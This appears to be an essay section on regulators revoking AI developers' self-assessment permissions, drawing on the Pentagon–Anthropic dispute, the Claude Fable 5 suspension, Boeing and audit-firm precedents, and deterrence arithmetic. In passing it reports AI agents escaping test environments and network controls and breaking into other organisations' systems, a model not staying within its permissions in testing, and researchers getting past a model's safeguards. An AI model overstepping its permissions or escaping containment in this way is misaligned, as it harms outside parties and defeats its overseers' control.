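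In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The court later observed that using the Act would imply Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would imply it was a danger.

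Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation with immediate effect and forbade military contractors to do business with the company, but allowed up to six months for the transition, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Claude was by then in wide use on military and national security platforms. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition took.

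The six months ran out on 27 August. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline, the Department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

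Others described a less smooth transition than Michael did. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprinted BBC report, cites several people who said that the Department was still using Claude a week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous. The missed deadline fits the sources' account somewhat better. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models were "not just plug and play".

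The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, the Washington court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one.

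On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### How far the dispute bears on revocation

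The Pentagon replaced Claude, the only frontier model on its classified networks, in a little over seven months, during a war. That should worry a developer that counts on a state being unable to do without its model. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the transition, which made the break much less disruptive than an overnight ban would have been. A regulator could limit disruption in a similar way by leaving a developer's existing models alone and requiring outside assessment only of new ones.

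But the government was angry, and its anger may largely explain the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". A finding that a developer's tests were inadequate would rarely provoke a president in the same way. The government also still wanted what Anthropic sold. Soon after the designation, the Department was still negotiating a contract and telling the company "we are very close here". By August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive settings. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that was not entirely aligned on the company. Which official holds the power to revoke may determine whether a state's dependence on a developer restrains it.

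The quarrel was, if anything, about a pessimistic assessment rather than an optimistic one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department that the company's training and testing gave it no confidence that Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Another developer could conclude that admitting a model's limits leads to losing government business. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, many times the most it could have earned under the 2025 agreement.

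The Washington court's majority, by contrast, thought the Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Even if the majority is right, a state that buys AI has an interest in hearing that the model is fit for the job. Its dependence can then lower q and also raise what a developer gains from optimism (G), since that gain now includes the state's business.

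In the Californian ruling, the court faulted the government for acting without giving Anthropic a proper chance to answer, and for offering a four-page memorandum as its entire justification. A regulator that set out the grounds for revocation in advance and heard the developer first would act more slowly, but it would be more likely to win in court, and the developer would know this.

### What the aviation regulator took back from Boeing

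Outside banking, the closest parallel to a self-assessment permission is the authority the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates to Boeing. Boeing employees check on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs and finished aircraft meet the rules. The FAA relies heavily on such delegation. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegates to the industry.

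Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about that software, so at least part of the understatement of the risk was deliberate.

In December 2018, before the second crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already alerted pilots to the danger, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China did, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

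Grounding an aircraft is comparable to recalling an AI model. The FAA was gentler with Boeing's delegated authority. In November 2019, it took back the task of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for Boeing's 787 after faults in production. It kept the whole task for nearly six years on the MAX and about three and a half on the 787. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. Boeing kept most of its other delegated authority throughout, which the FAA renewed in 2022 for three years instead of five and in 2025 for three more.

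So a regulator can withdraw part of a permission from a company with only one large rival, and keep it for years. But the part the FAA withdrew, issuing final certificates, concerns only whether each aircraft leaves the factory as the approved design requires, and the fault that killed people was in the design of the MAX. The FAA had inspectors who could issue the certificates, but not the engineers to take over Boeing's design work. There it relied on closer oversight, which Congress strengthened in December 2020. An AI regulator with few experts might likewise take back the checks it can manage, such as confirming that safeguards are switched on, and leave the developer to judge how dangerous the model is.

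The FAA also used a penalty that required no extra engineers. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, it limited production to 38 of the aircraft a month, and did not raise the limit until October 2025. Airlines kept the aircraft they already had, but Boeing lost sales. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an order that let it keep selling its current models but barred it from releasing anything more powerful until it had fixed its risk assessments.

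### Auditors and rating agencies

In March 2002, American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms that audited most large companies, with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left the firm before the trial. A jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 2003 that the four remaining large firms audited 78 percent of American listed companies, which accounted for 99 percent of all listed companies' sales.

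In August 2005, KPMG, one of the four big accounting firms left after Andersen's collapse, admitted helping wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors deferred the charges in return for $456 million, permanent limits on its tax business and an outside monitor. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. He very likely had Andersen in mind. Andersen's collapse very probably helped KPMG, but nobody can be sure that it decided the case, because KPMG had also admitted its guilt and cooperated, and prosecutors already had guidance from 1999 to consider harm to bystanders.

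Regulators have imposed penalties short of revocation on the large audit firms, even though there are only four. In 2004, a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking new listed audit clients for six months because its business dealings with one client had compromised its independence. Germany's audit regulator imposed a similar two-year ban on the firm in 2023, after the fraud at the payments company Wirecard. In 2024, China suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. This ban was much harsher because it also covered existing clients.

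In January 2013, the SEC barred Egan-Jones, a rating agency with a small staff, from giving recognised ratings of governments and asset-backed securities for at least 18 months. It found that the agency had exaggerated its experience when it applied for official recognition in both categories. Three years earlier, the SEC had investigated whether Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had misdescribed its procedures in an application, but it brought no case. The contrast suggests at first sight that regulators save their bans for dispensable firms, but the SEC explained its decision on Moody's by citing doubt about its jurisdiction over conduct in Europe.

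Standard & Poor's was also a giant, but in January 2015 the SEC barred it from rating one major type of commercial mortgage security for a year because it had misled investors about its method.

| Firm | What it lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019 | Issuing final certificates for the 737 MAX | Nearly six years, then returned in part |
| Ernst & Young, 2004 | New listed audit clients in the United States | Six months |
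| KPMG, 2005 | Parts of its tax business, but no audit work | Permanently |
| Egan-Jones, 2013 | Recognised ratings in two categories | At least 18 months |
| Standard & Poor's, 2015 | Ratings of one type of mortgage security | 12 months |

Egan-Jones had misled the SEC to obtain the permission, which is a very direct ground for revocation, so the fault explains its treatment at least as well as its size does. The bans on larger firms all left most of their business running. Because these are famous cases, we can't tell from them how often regulators found similar faults and did nothing. But they do suggest that being hard to replace protects a firm more from losing all of its business than from losing part of it.

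### Whether rivals make each developer replaceable

One objection is that AI has several competing developers, so a government can do without any one of them. Hegseth made this point when he told Anthropic that the Department had "many other vendors". In the United States, three to six companies are at or near the frontier, depending on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. That is more than the two makers of large airliners and about the same as the number of large auditors.

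There are fewer ready substitutes than there are companies. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon had agreements with four developers, yet Michael later called it a mistake that it had been "solely reliant on one model". The other three developers' models were not running on the classified networks, and getting them there takes time. Anthropic's security clearance had required 18 months of vetting. For a regulator, a substitute is a model that the affected agencies could switch to before the harm from waiting became intolerable.

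Rivals also need enough capacity to serve the customers who move. If five developers have equal shares and one has to stop serving some part of the market, each of the others must expand there by a quarter. With three developers, the remaining two must each expand by half. Rivals may not have the computing power to expand quickly.

A deeper difficulty is that the rivals may be at fault too, in which case competition does not make a developer easy to replace. The Pentagon moved towards OpenAI's tools in the same months that OpenAI's agents were escaping the company's network controls. If a regulator had revoked both companies' permissions over the containment failures that came to light in July 2026, neither could easily have replaced the other.

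Competition also affects the other terms of the inequality. Rivals raise the developer's loss from revocation, because customers who leave during a delay may not come back, but they also raise the gain from optimism. The earlier example had an even chance of discovery and no delay before the penalty. Under those conditions, if a developer with no close rival would gain $2 billion from optimism and lose $20 billion from revocation, and puts q at 0.1, its expected loss is $1 billion and optimism pays. If strong rivals raise q to 0.3, the loss to $25 billion and the gain to $4 billion, the expected loss rises to $3.75 billion. Optimism still pays, but the threat would have deterred the developer if competition had raised the gain slightly less.

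### Keeping a second supplier and an independent assessor

Michael's remedy for the Pentagon was to "get multiple models", since the leading one changes every month or so. This is also sound for deterrence, provided that the second model is already in use. Suppose that an agency loses $100 million for every month without a good model. Dropping its supplier at once would cost $700 million if it needed seven months to bring in another, but only $100 million if it already ran part of its work on a second model and could switch in one month. A government that expected $400 million of harm from leaving an unreliable developer in charge of its own assessments would drop the developer only if the second model was already in use.

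A government could test its readiness by moving some work to the second supplier for a week each year and recording what failed. It could also require developers to support a transition on fixed terms if they lose a permission or a contract. Anthropic volunteered such support, but a less cooperative company, or a bankrupt one, might not. Using several models on one platform still leaves the government dependent on that platform. The Pentagon changed the models inside Maven but kept Maven itself, which a single company, Palantir, runs.

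Mehta proposes heavier safeguards, modeled on the rules for the largest banks, for any laboratory whose failure or compromise would have consequences across the AI ecosystem. These safeguards could offset the protection that a laboratory's importance gives it. But the company would also learn from the designation that the government thinks it indispensable. The stricter treatment may not last, either. Mehta notes that the United States tightened its system for designating important financial firms in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to undo part of the change.

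A regulator that cannot judge a model without its developer's help gains nothing from having more suppliers. To judge models independently, it needs its own evaluators, computing power and a legal right of access that remains in force during a dispute with the developer. The expense is limited because testing a model costs far less than training one, and because the regulator only has to be good enough to take over the assessment of at least one kind of danger, not match every team at every company. Without that ability, it will be in the FAA's position, able to inspect the finished product but not to question the design.

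Public evaluators would also need some independence from the officials who buy AI or promote the industry. Congress addressed such a conflict in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and giving regulation to a separate body. In 1996, it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission, but the FAA still left much of the assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing because it lacked the engineers to do the work itself.

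## Revoking permission for a service that many people use

A regulator can revoke a developer's permission to assess its own risk without taking any model off the market. Someone else then assesses how dangerous the developer's models are. Depending on what the regulator requires after that, customers may notice no change or may lose a service they use every day.

### Who bears the cost

In the least disruptive version, outside evaluators assess the developer's next model before its release, and the current models stay on sale. The developer pays for the tests and loses sales while it waits. Its customers have little reason to complain, because they have never used the model they are waiting for.

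The regulator might also require more safeguards on a model already in use. Customers then bear part of the burden, because a stricter filter blocks some harmless requests too. Each customer loses only a little, so organised protest is unlikely.

A halt on new releases is harder on the developer than on its customers, since rivals can keep improving their products while it cannot. A recall of the newest model sends customers back to an older one, and a shutdown of the whole service forces them to find another supplier at once. Losing permission does not in itself lead to a recall or a shutdown, which a regulator would order only if it thought the model too dangerous to leave in use.

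| Measure, from least to most disruptive | What customers lose | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of the next model | Some weeks or months of an upgrade | The developer |
| More safeguards on current models | Some harmless requests | Customers, a little each |
| Halt on new releases | All upgrades from that developer | The developer and its investors |
| Recall of the newest model | The newest model | Its users and the developer |
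| Shutdown of the service | Everything that they run on it | Customers and the developer |

A threat to revoke permission is easier to believe when revocation would mainly hurt the developer. If many people use the service, revocation would hurt them too. The developer can fight the decision by lobbying and suing, but customers can also vote, and some of them are government departments.

### Three services that stopped

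A shutdown would affect a very large number of people. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 9 million paying business users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described that model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. However, the model was three days old, and the figure probably counts everyone who could have used it. Businesses have also built these tools into their work. A public dataset of code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contained 1.57 million from Anthropic's Claude Code alone by the end of March 2026.

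These figures show how many people use AI, but not how much they would lose without it. Three interruptions give some idea.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its algorithms. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries and found that the Italians' output, measured by how often they released finished software, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that bypass internet blocks.

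With a larger sample, the effect mostly disappeared. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same two economists found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as no significant overall change, except that programmers resolved fewer reported problems. The later estimate is probably better. But the ban is weak evidence about a shutdown today, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

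OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. No regulator was involved. Many users had grown attached to the older model's manner, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it to paying customers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

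Two weeks' notice may have helped, as may the six extra months in which people had moved to newer models. The first protest is still a warning to regulators, because users forced a reversal even though they had a newer and generally more capable model. An elected government could find such a group hard to ignore.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the closest case so far to a regulator recalling a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

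At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order took effect immediately. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news report, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that open Fable sessions ended in an error, while new ones ran on the customer's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

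The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. There were more than 100 of them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported by the German broadcaster DW, the government acted after Anthropic agreed to cooperate with it and to detect and address security risks proactively.

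Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing. American agencies otherwise have little power to demand these things, so they seem to have gained a good deal from the suspension. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the affair also frightened OpenAI into releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages. This is a journalist's guess, and OpenAI could have had its own reasons for caution.

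It is much less clear that the suspension deterred anyone from understating risk, because Anthropic may not have understated it. The company had said at the launch that nobody could make a model completely resistant to such tricks. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test the safeguards beforehand. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an obvious interest in that finding, but Techzine also judged the flaw minor, though it admitted knowing few of the details. The government did not explain its concern in the order.

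Punishing developers that assessed their risks accurately weakens deterrence. Suppose revocation would cost a developer $20 billion and an optimistic assessment carries a 15 percent chance of it. The expected loss is $3 billion. If an accurate assessment carries a 10 percent chance of revocation, optimism raises the chance by only 5 percentage points and the expected loss by $1 billion. Developers can therefore have little reason to be accurate even when they greatly fear an unpredictable regulator.

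The suspension showed that a government will act against a widely used model within days when it thinks national security is at stake. The government had also asked for Fable to be withdrawn voluntarily, but Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted.

### How much work the suspension disrupted

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment. She followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. She measured the share of their proposed code changes that a project accepted within seven days.

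When Fable was available, 82 percent of the first group's proposals listed it as the model used. During the suspension, less than 1 percent did, and about 75 percent listed Opus 4.8. The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, but this difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3. The programmers also didn't slow down. They opened 4.8 proposals a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

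The measure could easily miss a real loss. Projects were already accepting about 93 percent of these programmers' proposals before Fable came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers had accepted 95 percent of the changes themselves, so acceptance reflects their satisfaction rather than the quality of the code. One alternative calculation, which gave every programmer equal weight and included proposals that named no model, did find a significant difference of 3.6 points. The model was also only three days old, so nobody had had time to build a business around it.

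Even so, the result suggests that recalling a new model does its users little harm if they can return to a good older one. Hua found a similar pattern when programmers upgraded voluntarily. Across five upgrades in 2026, the acceptance rate fell by 0.9 points, which again could be chance.

Losing every AI model at once would be more disruptive than losing one. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to go without AI language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, gave up others and accepted poorer writing. Some took so much longer over their work that they had to change their schedules or work overtime. One student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week.

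Oh and colleagues chose people who depended on these tools, so the average worker would probably suffer less from losing them. But people with urgent deadlines may have declined to take part, as that student would have done, and a real shutdown would affect them too. The participants also found some benefits, such as a clearer understanding of their own work, but a regulator could not count on customers to appreciate them.

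### The halts that developers chose in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the months after the Fable suspension. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

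In late September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, until it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

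Customers kept using ChatGPT and Claude, and even received new models when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A developer can evidently stop work on future models without interrupting its existing service. It would therefore have trouble convincing a court or a minister that it could not obey a regulator's order to do the same.

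No regulator had ordered these halts. The immediate cause was that the companies' own agents had got out of test environments and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' systems. Continuing could have led to another break-in while newspapers were already watching, and the victims might have sued. Fear of the government may also have played a part, since both companies had just seen it suspend Fable. The public record doesn't show how much each of these motives mattered.

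The halts are therefore better evidence that developers can withstand an interruption than that the threat of one deters them. They followed visible failures that could recur within days. A developer might be less willing to stop over a danger that would take years to appear, such as help with a weapons project. A developer can also start its own pause at a convenient time and end it when it likes.

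Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company pausing while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. OpenAI's August pause had no such result, but it lasted only weeks, and Anthropic was holding back some of its own work at about the same time. If a regulator revoked one developer's permission for a year, it might have to stop while its competitors continued.

### Lowering the cost of acting

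Advance notice would spare customers much of the disruption. Anthropic's customers had no notice in June, while those who used GPT-4o in 2026 had two weeks. Notice would weaken deterrence only slightly. A developer that discounts future losses at 15 percent a year would give a loss six months away about 7 percent less weight than an immediate one. Notice can even increase the developer's loss, because customers who have had time to move their work to a rival may not come back.

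But advance notice leaves a dangerous model in use and gives the developer time to lobby for a reprieve. A regulator could restrict the dangerous function immediately and give notice before restricting the rest. In the Fable case, Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. If the government had first required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to that older model, most customers could have kept Fable for other work.

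The regulator would need a way to decide which dangers justify immediate action. Anthropic is working on a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a technique for getting round safeguards on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The technique in Amazon's report would presumably score low on the first measure, if weaker models can do the same. A regulator should be wary of a scale designed by the companies it would judge, but even a rough one known to everyone in advance would make its decisions more predictable.

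Revoking permission only for new models would disrupt customers even less. But the model whose risk the developer understated may already be on the market, and a developer that expects to lose its permission has a reason to release everything it can beforehand. The regulator could remove that incentive by treating any model released after the start of an inquiry as new.

A regulator could also put each model on probation, because users presumably become more dependent on a model over time. People had used Fable for three days when it disappeared, and GPT-4o for fifteen months. During a model's first three months, say, the regulator might be able to recall it on short notice, provided that the developer had kept the previous model running. OpenAI's users objected in August 2025 partly because the company had removed their old model on the day it introduced the new one.

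Customers also need continuity plans. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their important functions. As a last resort, their supervisors can tell them to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service. A similar rule for hospitals, utilities and government departments that rely on an AI model would weaken the developer's argument that nobody can do without the model. Each plan should name another company's model as well as an older one from the same developer, because a fault in the developer's security or monitoring could affect all its models.

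Developers need plans too. The American government had ordered a partial ban, which became total only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A regulator that wants to restrict a model by country, customer or type of request should find out beforehand whether the developer can do it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a power to stop a system until someone has used that power or tested it under independent observation. The yearly drill suggested for governments would provide such a test if developers ran it too and moved a small share of their traffic to the fallback model.

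### Stricter rules for widely used models

A regulator could also make stricter demands of an important developer before anything goes wrong. Mehta proposes bank-style safeguards that would depend on a laboratory's whole footprint, not the risk of any one model. They might include more independent audits, stronger network isolation and a cap on how fast the laboratory deploys its models.

Part of the proposal is a measure of how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

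exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each have a score from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. If two models use the same compute and are equally autonomous, but one has a reach of 1 and the other has a reach of 0.1, the first has ten times the exposure and needs much stronger safeguards.

The scores would be rough, and a developer would have reason to argue for low ones. Mehta's scheme also covers only models that companies use internally, leaving public services for a later stage. And if an important laboratory ignored the stricter rules, the regulator would still need a penalty it was willing to use.

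### Whether a milder measure deters enough

The obvious objection to all these measures is that a developer won't fear a penalty its customers barely notice. A heavy penalty that the regulator never uses deters nobody, but a mild one is a better deterrent only if it still hurts the developer.

It can, because the developer's loss and the public's loss need not be proportional. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month from its current models, and customers would lose $2 billion a month without them. Its next model would add $400 million a month to its profits and bring customers $200 million a month in benefits. With these invented figures, the two measures compare as follows:

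| Measure | Developer's loss ($ billion) | Customers' loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown for one month | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No new model for six months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The halt on new models costs the developer more than twice as much as the shutdown, but costs its customers just over half as much. A regulator should therefore be more willing to impose the halt, and the developer should fear it more.

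Hua's findings are a problem for this argument. If customers work just as well with an older model, they may not pay much for a newer one, and a developer that cannot release its next model may lose little. Only 27 percent of the Fable users' proposals named the model in the two weeks after it returned. Price may explain some of that, because most subscribers had to pay extra for Fable after 7 July. But if the next model would add only $100 million a month to profits, a six-month halt would cost the developer $600 million, less than the one-month shutdown would cost.

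A developer in that position also gains less by understating risk, since the main reward for optimism is an earlier release. Suppose that optimism brings a release forward by m months, and that revocation would delay a later model of the same value by T months. If each month is worth v to the developer, the threat deters when

m × v < p × q × T × v

The value of a month cancels out, leaving T > m ÷ (p × q), so the halt needed for deterrence does not depend on how much the model is worth. If there is a 50 percent chance of discovery and a 60 percent chance that the regulator then acts, the halt must last about seven months to deter a developer from an optimistic assessment that saves two months.

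The calculation leaves out the delay before discovery and whatever the developer saves on tests and safeguards, so the halt would have to be somewhat longer. It also assumes that the developer can survive the halt. A company that has borrowed heavily to train its next model might go bankrupt if it could not sell that model, and its existing service might then stop as well. The regulator would need a continuity plan for that service before it could credibly threaten such a company with even a halt on new releases.
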